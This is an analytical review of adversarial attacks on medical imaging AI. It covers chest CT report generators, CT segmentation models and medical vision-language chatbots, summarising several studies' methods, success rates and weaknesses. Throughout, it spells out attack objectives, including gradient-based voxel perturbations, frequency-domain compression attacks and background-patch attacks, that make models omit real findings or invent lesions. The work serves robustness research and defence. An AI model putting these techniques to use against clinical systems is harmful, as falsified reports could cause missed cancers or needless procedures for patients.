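Only one published experiment appears to have attacked models that write reports from 3D CT scans, although a recent preprint would be easy to miss. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) altered both the CT volume and the text prompt of two chest CT report generators, making them omit real findings and fabricate others. They presented the work at the Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference in July 2026 and believe it is the first demonstration of its kind.

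Irshad and colleagues designed their attack to cause specific clinical errors, not just to lower a score. Their threat model, Clinically Risky Adversarial Report Generation (CRA-RG), covers clinically realistic alterations to a chest CT report. They give nodules and lesions as examples of high-risk findings.

In the abstract, Irshad and colleagues report that both omission and fabrication succeeded, but they give no success rates. The abstract also leaves out the names of the two generators, the perturbation budget, the results of ablations (repeat runs with one part of the attack removed), the study's limitations and the model access the attack needed. It therefore supports the claim that both failures can happen, but doesn't show how often they happen or whether the altered scans would look normal to a radiologist.

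An attack's success rate would also have to exclude findings that the generator misses without an attack. *Decompose and Describe* gives an example in which five medical VLMs, including CT-CHAT, reported on the same CT scan with no attack involved. The scan had six abnormalities, including a lung nodule and emphysema, and the models often left some of them out.

### What the prompt adds

The scans came from RadGenome-Chest CT, which links report text to body regions. These links should make it easy to change a report's statements about the lungs without changing the rest. But all the dataset's scans come from one hospital, so the experiment can't show whether the attack works on scans from elsewhere.

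The prompt of a CT report generator can contain image information as well as an instruction. Reg2RG, which HKUST Smart Lab trained on RadGenome, works this way, though it may not be one of the two generators in the experiment. Its prompt has placeholders for the whole scan and for each region, which the software replaces with vectors computed from the image. The language model therefore receives text and image information as one sequence, and an attacker can change its output through either.

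When an attack changes both the prompt and the CT volume, it is hard to tell which change caused the errors in the report. If rewording the prompt is enough to remove a nodule from the report, the result provides little evidence about the model's robustness to altered scans. Separating the two effects would take four runs on each scan: with nothing changed, only the prompt changed, only the volume changed, and both changed.

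An attacker needs access to the scan somewhere between the scanner and the model to alter the volume, and access to the reporting software to alter the prompt. Someone with access to the reporting software may also be able to edit the finished report, which is much simpler than an adversarial attack. The prompt is a more realistic target if it includes text that many people can edit, such as the patient's history or the reason for the scan.

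The two closest other attacks use chest X-rays, and neither targets a model that reads CT volumes. *CoRPA* (2025) also starts from clinical errors and generates X-ray images from altered clinical concepts. *Medusa* (2025) perturbs an image so that a system retrieves misleading documents and then writes a misleading answer.

### A missed nodule and an invented lesion

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker has a chest CT for a cough, and the scan shows a solid 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. The generator's draft describes the nodule and recommends another CT in 6 to 12 months, a usual interval for a nodule of this size. After an attack, the draft reads "No suspicious pulmonary nodule" and omits the recommendation.

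The nodule is still visible in the images, so a radiologist who reads the whole scan before signing may add it back to the report. If the radiologist relies on the draft, the referring doctor may see only the report and have no reason to order the second scan. If the nodule is a cancer that doubles in volume every 200 days, it will be about 11 mm across after one year and 16 mm after two.

Suppose another patient has clear lungs, and an attack adds "Spiculated 15 mm nodule in the left upper lobe, suspicious for malignancy" to the draft. (A spiculated nodule has spiky edges, a warning sign of cancer.) The doctor refers the patient for a PET scan or a biopsy, and a biopsy can make the lung collapse.

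Irshad and colleagues mention unnecessary biopsies as a possible harm, but several people who look at the images would first have to miss the error. The radiologist who performs a lung biopsy usually guides the needle with CT and would find nothing to sample at the reported position. A repeat scan and weeks of worry are more likely harms. A biopsy becomes more plausible if a harmless scar in the same place could pass for the lesion.

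Omitting a finding seems more dangerous in this setting than reporting a false one, because a false finding makes people go back to the images, where they can discover the error, while an omission gives them no reason to look.

The harm also depends on the patient. CRIMSON (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring chest X-ray reports, weights false and missing findings according to the patient's age, the reason for the examination and clinical guidelines. On a similar scale for CT, missing a 3 mm nodule in a 25-year-old who has never smoked would count for much less than missing a smoker's 7 mm nodule. A study that counted every nodule as equally high-risk would overstate the harm from some successful attacks.

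### How an attack forces a chosen report

An attacker who has white-box access can begin with the report they want the model to write. The simplest choice is the model's own report on the original scan with one finding changed. Call this target report $y^*$, with fragments $y^*_1$ to $y^*_T$. The attacker looks for a change to the scan, $\delta$, and possibly an altered prompt, $q'$, that make the target as probable as possible:

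$$\min_{\delta,\,q'} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(y^*_t \mid x+\delta,\, q',\, y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}\right) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every voxel } i.$$

This is the general form of such an attack, and the objective that Irshad and colleagues used may differ in its details.

To calculate the sum, the attacker runs the model as if it had already written the beginning of the target report and reads off the probability of the next fragment. The less likely the fragment is, the more it adds to the sum. For the smoker, the original scan makes "No" unlikely at the start of the sentence about nodules, so that word adds a lot.

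The attacker then works backwards through the model. The language model's gradient shows how a small change to each visual token would affect the sum. The projector and the encoder turn this into a gradient for each voxel. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, and $J_P$ and $J_E$ are tables of how strongly each output of the projector and the encoder responds to each of its inputs, the calculation is

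$$\nabla_x L = J_E^{\top} J_P^{\top} \, \nabla_v L.$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the scan in small steps while the model's parameters stay fixed. The encoder's attention layers mix information from different blocks, so voxels far from the nodule also get a gradient. The attack can therefore change the sentence about the nodule partly by altering voxels elsewhere in the chest. Words in the prompt are discrete and can't be changed in small steps, so an attacker has to search among alternative wordings.

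A lower sum doesn't guarantee that the finding has changed. For example, a target report might have 190 routine fragments, each with a probability of 0.90, and a decisive "No" with a probability of 0.02. Raising the "No" to 0.60 would reverse the finding and lower the sum by 3.4. Raising each routine fragment from 0.90 to 0.92 would lower the sum more, by 4.2, but leave the nodule in the report. The only reliable test is to have the model write a report from the altered scan and then read that report. This also reveals cases where the model picks a different word early on and then writes something other than the target.

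Fabrication can be harder, depending on how specific the target is. Suppose the model has begun to describe an abnormality, and the probability of "nodule" is 0.3, of "15 mm" 0.02, of "spiculated" 0.05 and of "left upper lobe" 0.25, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole description is then about 1 in 13,000. An attacker who would accept any nodule, anywhere in the lungs, has a much easier task. Success rates for fabrication are hard to compare unless researchers state how closely the report had to match the target.

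### Attacking the visual tokens instead

An attacker can also ignore the words and try to change the visual tokens. They choose a second scan, $x^*$, that shows what they want the model to report, and make the tokens of the attacked scan resemble those of the second one. If $f(x)$ is the full set of tokens for scan $x$, written as one long vector, a common objective is

$$\min_{\delta} \; 1 - \frac{f(x+\delta)\cdot f(x^*)}{\lVert f(x+\delta)\rVert \, \lVert f(x^*)\rVert}.$$

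The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In an untargeted version, the attacker drops the second scan and pushes the tokens away from their original values.

A token attack doesn't need the language model or the prompt, and if it targets the encoder's output before the projector, an attacker needs only the encoder to compute it. Such an attack might therefore transfer between CT report generators that share an encoder, but no published work has tested this. The drawback is that the second scan comes from a different patient, so copying all its tokens would bring in that patient's heart, spine and other diseases along with the nodule.

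Editing a model's internal state can apparently change a single finding in its report. *SliceWorld* (2026) describes a CT report generator with an internal variable for lesions, which its developers can edit directly. In one example, they set the variable to zero, and the report no longer mentioned an opacity next to the lining of the lung but kept the surrounding anatomical description. In another, they inserted a lesion variable, and the report gained an adrenal mass without changes to unrelated findings. The developers warn against mistaking these edits for physical changes to the image. An attacker who can alter only the scan would still have to find voxel values that produce the same internal state.

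Changing the tokens also doesn't necessarily change the words. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) describes generators that omit abnormalities that can still be recovered from their visual representations. If a language model leaves out a real nodule that is present in its tokens, it may leave out a false one as well. A token attack on such a model could appear to succeed when measured by cosine similarity but leave the report unchanged. An attack on the words avoids this problem because its success is measured on the report itself.

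### Both attacks on models that read point clouds

Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, compared attacks on words and on tokens, but with everyday objects instead of patients. They tested two models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, which describe an object in words from a point cloud, a list of points in space that traces the object's surface. Each cloud had 8,192 coloured points. The objects came from ModelNet40 (2,468 objects in 40 categories) and Objaverse (3,000 objects of more varied kinds).

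Liu and Cheung had full access to both models. An untargeted attack succeeded if the model named any wrong category, while a targeted attack succeeded only if it named the category of another object picked at random. They attacked only objects that the model had identified correctly, so its ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the success rate. They penalized distortion of the shape rather than setting a fixed limit, raising the penalty after each success and lowering it after each failure. They used GPT-4 to judge whether two descriptions referred to the same kind of object.

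| Model and objects | Any wrong category, token attack | Any wrong category, word attack | Chosen category, token attack | Chosen category, word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, ModelNet40 | 85.4% | 82.6% | 14.1% | 12.1% |
| PointLLM, Objaverse | 91.4% | 69.7% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | 92.9% | 91.7% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT4Point, Objaverse | 93.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 20.8% |

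The attacks could easily make the models give a wrong answer, but rarely the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since each ModelNet40 object has 39 wrong categories and only one is the target. The targeted attacks did have some control over the answer, because they succeeded more often than the 2.6% expected from picking a wrong category at random. They also distorted the objects more than untargeted attacks did. For token attacks on PointLLM with ModelNet40, the Chamfer distance, a measure of the overall change in shape, was 3.6 times as high in the targeted version.

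Liu and Cheung's tables don't include a random-noise control, so some of the untargeted success may reflect general fragility.

GPT-4 scored longer descriptions from 0 to 100 based on how many attributes in a reference caption the model got right. Untargeted token attacks reduced PointLLM's score from 46.6 to 26.4 and GPT4Point's from 48.4 to 9.9. Word attacks reduced the scores slightly less, to 31.8 and 11.2.

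The word attack became the stronger one when the attacker wanted a particular caption. Before the attack, GPT4Point's descriptions scored 4.2 against the target captions, which belonged to other objects. The token attack raised this to 17.5 and the word attack to 27.7. PointLLM's score rose from 4.0 to only 7.1 and 9.6, respectively. This suggests that token attacks are good for confusing a model, but word attacks are better for making it write a particular text. A CT attack that targets one sentence is closer to the latter task.

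Liu and Cheung also investigated why the targeted attacks so often failed. They removed all limits on how far the points could move, but word attacks still reached the chosen category only 16% to 24% of the time. When they changed the encoder's output directly instead of the point cloud, the success rate rose to between 49% and 85%. The language models were therefore fairly easy to steer, and the difficulty was finding a point cloud that made the encoder produce the right output.

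They attribute this to an irregular encoder, in which moving the points slightly doesn't lead smoothly towards the desired output. Another possibility is that no point cloud produces some of the successful internal values. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the gap is a reason for caution about *SliceWorld*'s edits, because a model that responds to a change in its internal state may be much harder to steer through its input.

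### How far the point-cloud results carry over to CT

An attack on a CT scan changes the brightness of voxels but not their positions. The noise in every scan can hide a change of 10 HU, whereas moving a point in a point cloud even slightly can leave a visible spike or dent in a smooth surface. An attacker can therefore alter much more of a CT scan than of a point cloud before anyone is likely to notice.

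A CT volume also has far more values to alter than a point cloud. PointLLM's 8,192 input points have 24,576 coordinates, while NV-Reason-CT's input has about 7.1 million voxels, 288 times as many. Voxels lie on a regular grid, like the pixels of a photograph, whereas a point cloud has no fixed order or spacing. Liu and Cheung note that targeted attacks on VLMs that read ordinary images are often highly effective, and they regard the irregularity of point clouds as one reason 3D models are harder to train and attack. If they are right, CT report generators may be easier to steer than PointLLM. Irshad and colleagues report success, which fits this view, but it is weak support because they give no success rate.

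The tasks also differ, because turning a vase into a car means changing the description of the whole object, while removing a nodule from a report may mean changing only one word. Omitting a finding should therefore be easier than the targeted attacks in the table. Fabricating a lesion of a chosen size in a chosen lobe may be closer to them in difficulty.

Liu and Cheung made neighbouring points move together so that the altered 3D objects stayed realistic. This smoothing cut the success rate of targeted word attacks on PointLLM from 15.6% to 8.2% with ModelNet40, and from 18.8% to 9.4% with Objaverse. For GPT4Point, the rates fell from 18.1% to 10.3% and from 21.7% to 14.9%, respectively. Checking a CT volume for continuity between slices might weaken attacks in the same way, because the attacker would have to keep the perturbation smooth from slice to slice. However, a CT volume has many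 more voxels than these objects have points, which could make up for some of the loss.

Liu and Cheung's attacks were all white-box and targeted models that pass a gradient from the output words back to the input. They note that many models of whole 3D scenes rely on a separate segmentation network and precomputed features, which blocks the gradient. Reg2RG has a similar structure because a separate model, SAT, outlines the organs before Reg2RG processes the scan. An attacker could treat those outlines as fixed and alter only the tissue inside them. But SAT might outline the altered scan differently, which could change the report in ways the attacker's calculation didn't include.

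## Attack experiments on CT models that segment or detect

Reg2RG relies on a segmentation model, which labels every voxel of a scan as part of a particular organ or as background. Segmentation models for CT use much the same kinds of encoder as report generators, but their errors are easier to measure because software can compare their output with a reference map voxel by voxel.

The usual measure is the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of voxels that the model assigns to an organ and $B$ is the set inside the reference outline,

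$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

The score is 0 when the two sets don't overlap and 1 when they are identical, and researchers often multiply it by 100. On that scale, a model that finds 800 of a tumour's 1,000 voxels and wrongly includes 200 others scores 80.

### Six segmentation models under attack

Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, attacking six models. U-Net and SegResNet are convolutional, so they build their output from neighbouring voxels. UNETR and SwinUNETR add transformer layers, which can also relate distant parts of the scan. The two versions of UMamba combine convolutions with Mamba layers, which process the volume as one long sequence with less computation than a transformer.

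Malik and colleagues trained each model from scratch on four datasets: BTCV (30 abdominal CTs), AbdomenCT-1k (1,112 abdominal CTs), Hecktor (524 CT/PET scans of head and neck tumours) and ACDC (150 MRI scans of the heart). Their pixel-based attacks, which included PGD, changed voxel values directly within a budget of 8/255. On BTCV, white-box PGD lowered the Dice score by 24 to 61 points, depending on the model, while random noise lowered it by less than 2 points.

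They rescaled intensities to between 0 and 1 but don't give the HU range they kept. The attack budget would be 63 HU for a 2000 HU range, but only 13 HU for a 400 HU soft-tissue range.

They also used each model's perturbations against the other five. The table gives the U-Net's Dice scores under perturbations computed on the U-Net itself and on SegResNet.

| Scans | No attack | PGD, from U-Net | PGD, from SegResNet | Frequency attack, from U-Net | Frequency attack, from SegResNet |
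|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV, abdominal CT | 75.7 | 32.1 | 73.3 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k, abdominal CT | 76.8 | 29.1 | 73.8 | 20.9 | 38.5 |
| ACDC, heart MRI | 85.5 | 21.4 | 84.4 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Hecktor, head and neck CT/PET | 73.9 | 34.1 | 61.9 | 44.3 | 69.1 |

The contrast is sharpest on the heart MRI scans, where PGD lowered the U-Net's score to 21 with the U-Net's own gradient but left it at 84 with SegResNet's. Abdominal CT shows the same pattern. Across all pairs of models on BTCV, transferred PGD lowered the target's score by an average of 1.3 to 4.4 points, depending on which model supplied the perturbation. The frequency-based attack lowered it by 32 to 48 points.

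On Hecktor, unlike on the other datasets, PGD transferred better than the frequency attack. This exception matters because Hecktor's targets are tumours, which are closer than whole organs to the findings that matter in a report. White-box PGD also lowered the Dice scores of all six models to between 33 and 35. A model would score about that if it missed both kinds of tumour entirely and the average included the background as a third, almost perfect class. Malik and colleagues don't state whether they counted the background, so this explanation is a guess, but it would mean that the attack removed nearly every correct tumour voxel. They trained the Hecktor models for only 500 passes through the data, compared with 5,000 for the others, which may also have affected the result.

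### Why the frequency-based attack transferred

Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, developed the frequency-based attack. It works like JPEG compression, except that an optimiser chooses which information to throw away. The attack divides the volume into cubes and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to describe each cube as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual shading to fine grain. Each pattern has a coefficient $c$ for its strength, which the attack rounds to a multiple of a whole number $q$:

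$$c' = q \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{q}\right).$$

With $q = 20$, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40 and a coefficient of 9 becomes 0, which removes its pattern from the cube. Each pattern has its own $q$, which the attack raises or lowers by 1 at each step, in the direction that worsens the segmentation while keeping the altered scan structurally similar to the original. The attack caps $q$ instead of using a perturbation budget.

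The attack does more damage when it compresses the scan in three-dimensional cubes than when it compresses each slice separately. In one comparison on UNETR, the Dice score fell from 74.3 without an attack to 61.7 with slices and 52.5 with cubes. The damage increased with cube size.

Malik and colleagues tested which patterns mattered by filtering the finished perturbations and adding back only the slow variations or only the fine ones. The slow variations caused most of the damage. The researchers suggest that slow variations affect broad structures on which many models rely, while PGD fits its perturbation too closely to the model that supplied the gradient. A one-step attack was weaker than PGD on that model but usually transferred a little better to others, which supports the idea that PGD overfits.

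Another possible explanation is that heavy compression removes information any model would need. On the heart scans, the frequency attack left the U-Net with a Dice score between 50 and 55 whichever of the six models the attacker had used. If the choice of model hardly matters, the optimisation may not be contributing much. The attacked heart scans also looked less like their originals than the attacked scans in the other datasets did. Compressing the scans equally hard without optimising $q$ would separate the two explanations, but neither paper includes this control. The strength of the compression does matter. On BTCV, an attack computed on one of the UMamba models left the U-Net with a Dice score of 73.3 when the maximum $q$ was 20, and 35.2 when it was 30.

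For report generators, the slow variations are more worrying because resampling a scan to 2 mm voxels smooths out fine grain but leaves gradual shading mostly intact. Resistance to PGD may not help either. Hanif and colleagues trained a UNETR on PGD perturbations, and it scored 65.5 under PGD but only 42.5 under the frequency attack.

### Architecture and large-scale training

SegResNet lost the most on average across the white-box tests (47 points), and UNETR lost the least (34). The paper's abstract describes Mamba models as the most vulnerable, which fits the transfer results better than it fits these averages. The advantage of transformers depended on the data. Under PGD on BTCV, UNETR and SwinUNETR kept scores of 48 and 54, while the other four models fell to between 20 and 32. On the heart scans, all six ended between 20 and 25. These results are weak evidence that NV-Reason-CT, which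 has a transformer encoder, would resist attacks better than Merlin, which has a convolutional one.

The evidence on large-scale training comes from one model, SAM-Med3D, which was trained on a large collection of segmentation datasets. On BTCV scans altered by frequency attacks on the six smaller models, SAM-Med3D scored between 65 and 67, while the U-Net fell to between 29 and 44 when the attack was computed on another model. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to broad training. However, SAM-Med3D also receives a prompt, typically a click on the organ, that marks the organ's location. Malik and colleagues did not compute attacks on SAM-Med3D itself, so its white-box robustness is unknown.

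### A model that tests CT protocols

Hospitals try to use the lowest radiation dose that still shows what the radiologist needs to see. To compare scanner settings, they scan a phantom, a plastic block with objects of known size inside, and ask people whether they can see the objects. A model observer is software that replaces those people. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a model observer that rates, from 0 to 3, its confidence that an object is present and predicts the object's position.

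The phantom contained cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide with contrasts of 45 and 55 HU, and the data were 30,000 single slices. All the attacks were white-box and untargeted. Single-step gradient attacks on the confidence rating succeeded in up to 75% of cases at perturbation levels that Balli and colleagues describe as imperceptible. Attacks on the position succeeded in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, succeeded in 52% of cases for the rating and 55% for the position.

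The 75% figure makes the attack seem more severe than it is, because a change from "certainly present" to the next rating down counts as a success. The model rounds a continuous score to get its rating, so a small change is enough when the score is close to a boundary. The share of objects whose rating fell from clearly visible to absent would be a better guide to omission in a report.

Balli and colleagues then retrained the model with new perturbations generated throughout training. The success rate of Carlini-Wagner attacks on the rating fell from 52% to 7%, or to 12.5% when they also trained against attacks on the position. This retraining did not measurably reduce agreement with human observers. Retraining on a fixed set of perturbed images made in advance had not helped. The retrained model was still vulnerable to larger perturbations, and single-step attacks succeeded up to about 60%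 of the time.

This task is easier on a phantom than on a patient because the background is uniform, the model looks for only one kind of object, and there are no vessel-like structures to mistake for nodules. Adversarial training had little downside here, but that may not hold for a model that has to describe a whole chest.

### Perturbations that keep the texture normal

Balli and colleagues also measured 93 radiomic features, which are numerical measures of brightness and texture, in 723 pairs of original and attacked slices. Most features barely changed. But when an attack on the rating succeeded, cluster shade, which measures asymmetry in the brightness of neighbouring pixels, rose by about 35% for the single-step attack and 20% for Carlini-Wagner. Software may therefore be able to measure the effects of a perturbation that people can't see.

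An attacker who expects such a check has to fool the model without disturbing the texture. *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* (Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this can be done by searching for perturbations that change a model's output as much as possible while keeping the Fréchet radiomic distance small. This distance, introduced in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), compares sets of images by their radiomic features and is sensitive to both image corruption and adversarial attacks. Like the frequency attack, the search altered DCT coefficients, but instead of using gradients, it moved a swarm of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far.

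When Mahmoud and colleagues required a distance of 0.05 or less, attacks on several medical imaging models mostly failed. They conclude that radiomic realism intrinsically limits adversarial attacks.

That conclusion seems too strong. A search without gradients is much weaker than PGD, particularly on a scan, which has so many variables, so its failure doesn't show that no suitable perturbation exists. An attacker with white-box access could add the radiomic features to the PGD loss and look for a perturbation that fools the model while keeping those features normal. The result does suggest that an attacker without such access would find it hard to make a perturbed scan look statistically normal. This may be especially hard for the frequency attack, because rounding away weak patterns should change the texture. If so, the attack that transfers best between CT models would also be among the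 easiest to detect, though nobody has tested this.

A hospital would also have to set the threshold for individual scans, whose texture varies with the scanner, the dose and the reconstruction filter. A threshold strict enough to catch an attack might reject many ordinary scans.

### Do these results apply to report generators?

The best reason to think that attacks on segmentation models are relevant to report generators is *U-VLM*. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net to segment chest CTs, retrained its encoder to classify 18 abnormalities, then froze the encoder and trained a small language model to write reports from its output. Macro-F1 on CT-RATE was 0.415, compared with 0.292 without the segmentation stage. The reports evidently benefit from what the encoder learned in segmentation, so a perturbation that disrupts those features would probably make the reports worse too.

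Most generators have a weaker connection to segmentation. According to a comparison by Shi and colleagues, CT-CHAT's encoder was trained to match scans to reports, and Merlin's was trained on both matching and classification. NV-Reason-CT's encoder uses Primus, a design from segmentation research, but Myronenko and colleagues started from COLIPRI weights, which did not come from that research. The abdominal CT results suggest that a similar architecture is not enough for PGD attacks to transfer, since even models trained on the same scans were barely affected by one another's perturbations. An attack transferred between two generators that started from the same pretrained encoder would fall somewhere between a white-box attack and a transfer between unrelated models, but Malik and colleagues did not test such a pair.

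Segmentation itself may also partly explain why attacks transfer poorly. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with photographs and attributes it partly to how segmentation models use context. Its method raised transfer success by an average of 8.55% over the previous best. Models that give one answer for a whole image are easier targets. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), black-box attacks on vision transformers that classify medical images succeeded 91% to 93% of the time. Reporting that a patient has a nodule is closer to classifying an image than to outlining the nodule, so the segmentation results may underestimate how well attacks transfer between report generators.

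The steps after the encoder could weaken or strengthen an attack. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs for ordinary images that save time by ranking the visual tokens and discarding the lowest. Even random noise did more harm when the models discarded tokens, and the harm grew as they kept fewer. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers kept the noisy image but reused the ranking from the clean one, so the noise had mainly caused the models to discard the wrong tokens. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) targets the same weakness with access only to the encoder.

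Neither CT-CHAT nor NV-Reason-CT discards tokens by rank, so neither has a ranking that an attack could disrupt. The number of tokens may also matter less than it seems, since *U-VLM* did about equally well with 384 and 3,072. However, Shi and colleagues did not test either version under attack.

How the language model writes reports probably matters more. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well abnormalities could be recovered at each stage of a CT report generator, using AUROC, the probability that a scan with an abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. AUROC was 0.848 for the visual tokens, stayed almost the same through the language model's layers, and dropped to 0.739 in the written report. *Decompose and Describe* kept one encoder frozen and raised macro-F1 on CT-RATE from 15.9% to 39.0% by changing only how the language model learned to report.

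Part of an attack's effect on the tokens could be lost in the same way, which would hinder fabrication more than omission. Suppose a model writes whichever option is more probable and gives a real nodule a probability of 0.55. Lowering this to 0.49 is enough to remove the nodule from the report. For a patient without a nodule, the probability might be 0.05, and the attacker would have to raise it to 0.51 to add one to the report. Language models compute their choices on the log-odds scale, where the second change is about 12 times as large as the first.

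### An experiment that could decide it

The clearest test would attach a segmentation model, a simple abnormality classifier and a report generator to one frozen encoder. Researchers would compute perturbations against the segmentation output alone, with the budget set in HU, and measure the damage to all three outputs. Random noise and unoptimised compression of the same strength would serve as controls.

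If the classifier and the reports lost similar shares of the findings they had got right before the attack, the weakness would lie in the shared encoder. If the classifier failed but the reports stayed accurate, the language model would be reducing the attack's effect. If the reports failed but the classifier still worked, that would suggest a weakness in the language model or the compression. Repeating the test with different token counts would help to tell those two apart.

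*U-VLM* is nearly ready for this experiment. Its code is public, its encoder stays frozen while the language model is trained, and Shi and colleagues have already trained versions with different token counts and language models. Because the classification stage may have altered the encoder, they would need to train a new segmentation output on the final encoder. *MedVL-SAM2* (2026), a single 3D model that both segments scans and writes reports, is another candidate if both tasks use the same features. A direct attack on the report, like the one Irshad and colleagues carried out, should be run on the same scans to show how much damage is possible when the attacker doesn't have to go through segmentation.

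## Attack experiments on medical models that read single images and text

Researchers have attacked medical VLMs that read single images far more often than they have attacked CT report generators, and have published more quantitative results. Some of these models are commercial chatbots. A doctor who pastes one slice of a CT scan into a chatbot and asks for the findings is using it as a crude report generator, so the chatbot's weaknesses matter in themselves. The attack results are weaker evidence about generators that process the whole volume with a 3D encoder. How well they carry over depends on whether the attacker changes the pixels, hides an instruction in the input, or corrupts the past reports that some generators look up.

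### Changing the pixels around a lesion

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) built MedFocusLeak, an attack that can make a model ignore a lesion by altering only the background of the image. They computed the perturbations on four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches photographs with captions, then used them against six other VLMs without access to those models' parameters. The test set had 1,000 images, including X-rays, single CT and MRI slices, mammograms, ultrasound images and skin photographs.

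The attack first has GPT-4 write a plausible but wrong diagnosis for the image, then prints it on a blank white picture. An optimiser adjusts the picture and the wording in turn to produce the target. A segmentation model then outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack selects the ten largest square patches outside it. PGD changes only those patches, in 300 steps and within a budget of 16/255, to move CLIP's representation of the altered image towards that of the target.

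Another part of the loss acts on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the text. If $A_{\text{lesion}}$ and $A_{\text{background}}$ are the total weights on the two regions, this part is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log A_{\text{lesion}} - \log A_{\text{background}}.$$

Part of the attack moves weight from the lesion to the background by lowering the log of the ratio of lesion weight to background weight. A shift from 60% on the lesion to 30%, for example, lowers this value from 0.41 to -0.85. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this part, the attack's main score on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

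That score, MTR, comes from GPT-4, which compares the model's findings before and after the attack. GPT-4 gives a high rating if the diagnosis has changed in a plausible way and a low one if the text now describes the wrong kind of scan. AvgSim is the similarity between the original and attacked images, as measured by a medical version of CLIP, with 1 for identical images. The table shows MTR on the CT slices alongside the best result from five earlier attacks.

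| Model attacked, CT slices | MTR, MedFocusLeak | MTR, best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| InternVL 8B | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The attack transfers to the two commercial models, though less well than to three of the four open ones. It's unclear whether 0.47 is an average rating or the share of images above some threshold, because the paper calls it both a score and a success rate. The comparison also lacks a random-noise control.

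The published values of the combined score, MAS, don't seem to match its definition. Ghosh and colleagues define MAS as a weighted geometric mean of MTR and AvgSim, which can't be lower than both numbers. But for GPT-5 on CT, they report a MAS of 0.40 with an MTR of 0.47 and an AvgSim of 0.85. The published values look like simple products (0.47 × 0.85 = 0.40). The attacks on CT rank the same under either formula if MTR and AvgSim have equal weight, but the published MAS values aren't comparable with values computed from the definition.

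Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the quality of 30 attacked images of each type, and their ratings don't quite support Ghosh and colleagues' description of the perturbations as imperceptible. On their scale, 5 meant the image was indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeable but still interpretable changes. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5. On a CT slice, 16 grey levels correspond to 25 HU in a soft-tissue window 400 HU wide and 94 HU in a lung window 1500 HU wide, so the raters could plausibly have noticed something. With a budget of 4/255, MTR on Gemini 2.5 Pro across all image types was still 0.33, compared with 0.48 at the full budget.

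In a much smaller experiment, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) compared white-box and transfer attacks on MedGemma, Google's open medical model. Their paper, *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. White-box attacks on MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time. Transfer attacks, which they computed on other public models, succeeded 37% of the time on MedGemma, 44% on GPT-5, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

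The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 18 cases. If each case counts once, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's 44% runs from about 25% to 66%. Only three of the images are CT, so the results provide almost no evidence about CT in particular. The gap between more than 80% and 37% on MedGemma is more informative, because only the attacker's access changed. It suggests that a hospital running an openly available model faces a greater risk than one whose model the attacker can only imitate.

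An attacker may also not know what the user will ask. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) looked for perturbations that work across different questions about the same medical image. One optimiser changes the image to make the model's answer wrong, while a second adjusts text that accompanies the question to make the attack fail. An image that still causes errors despite the adjusted text should also cause them with an ordinary question. On three medical VLMs and four question-answering datasets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline.

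Like the attack that transferred best between CT segmentation models, SPARTA changes the image's frequency patterns instead of individual pixels. The average doesn't show how much of the five-point gain came from the frequency changes and how much from the adversarial text. The gain may matter less for a CT report generator than for a chatbot, because reporting software usually sends the same request for every scan. The encoders of CT-CHAT and NV-Reason-CT also process the scan without the prompt, so if an attack removes a nodule from their visual tokens, rewording the question can't restore it.

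### Would a background attack work on a whole volume?

White-box attacks probably carry over best to CT, since PGD needs only a gradient from the report back to the voxels, and the open CT generators provide one. MedFocusLeak would need more changes. It divides the image into lesion and background, which makes sense when the question concerns one lesion. But a chest report also covers the heart, bones and upper abdomen, so tissue that is background for a lung nodule is described in another sentence. Changing that tissue might alter several findings at once, and a radiologist is more likely to be suspicious of a report with many odd statements.

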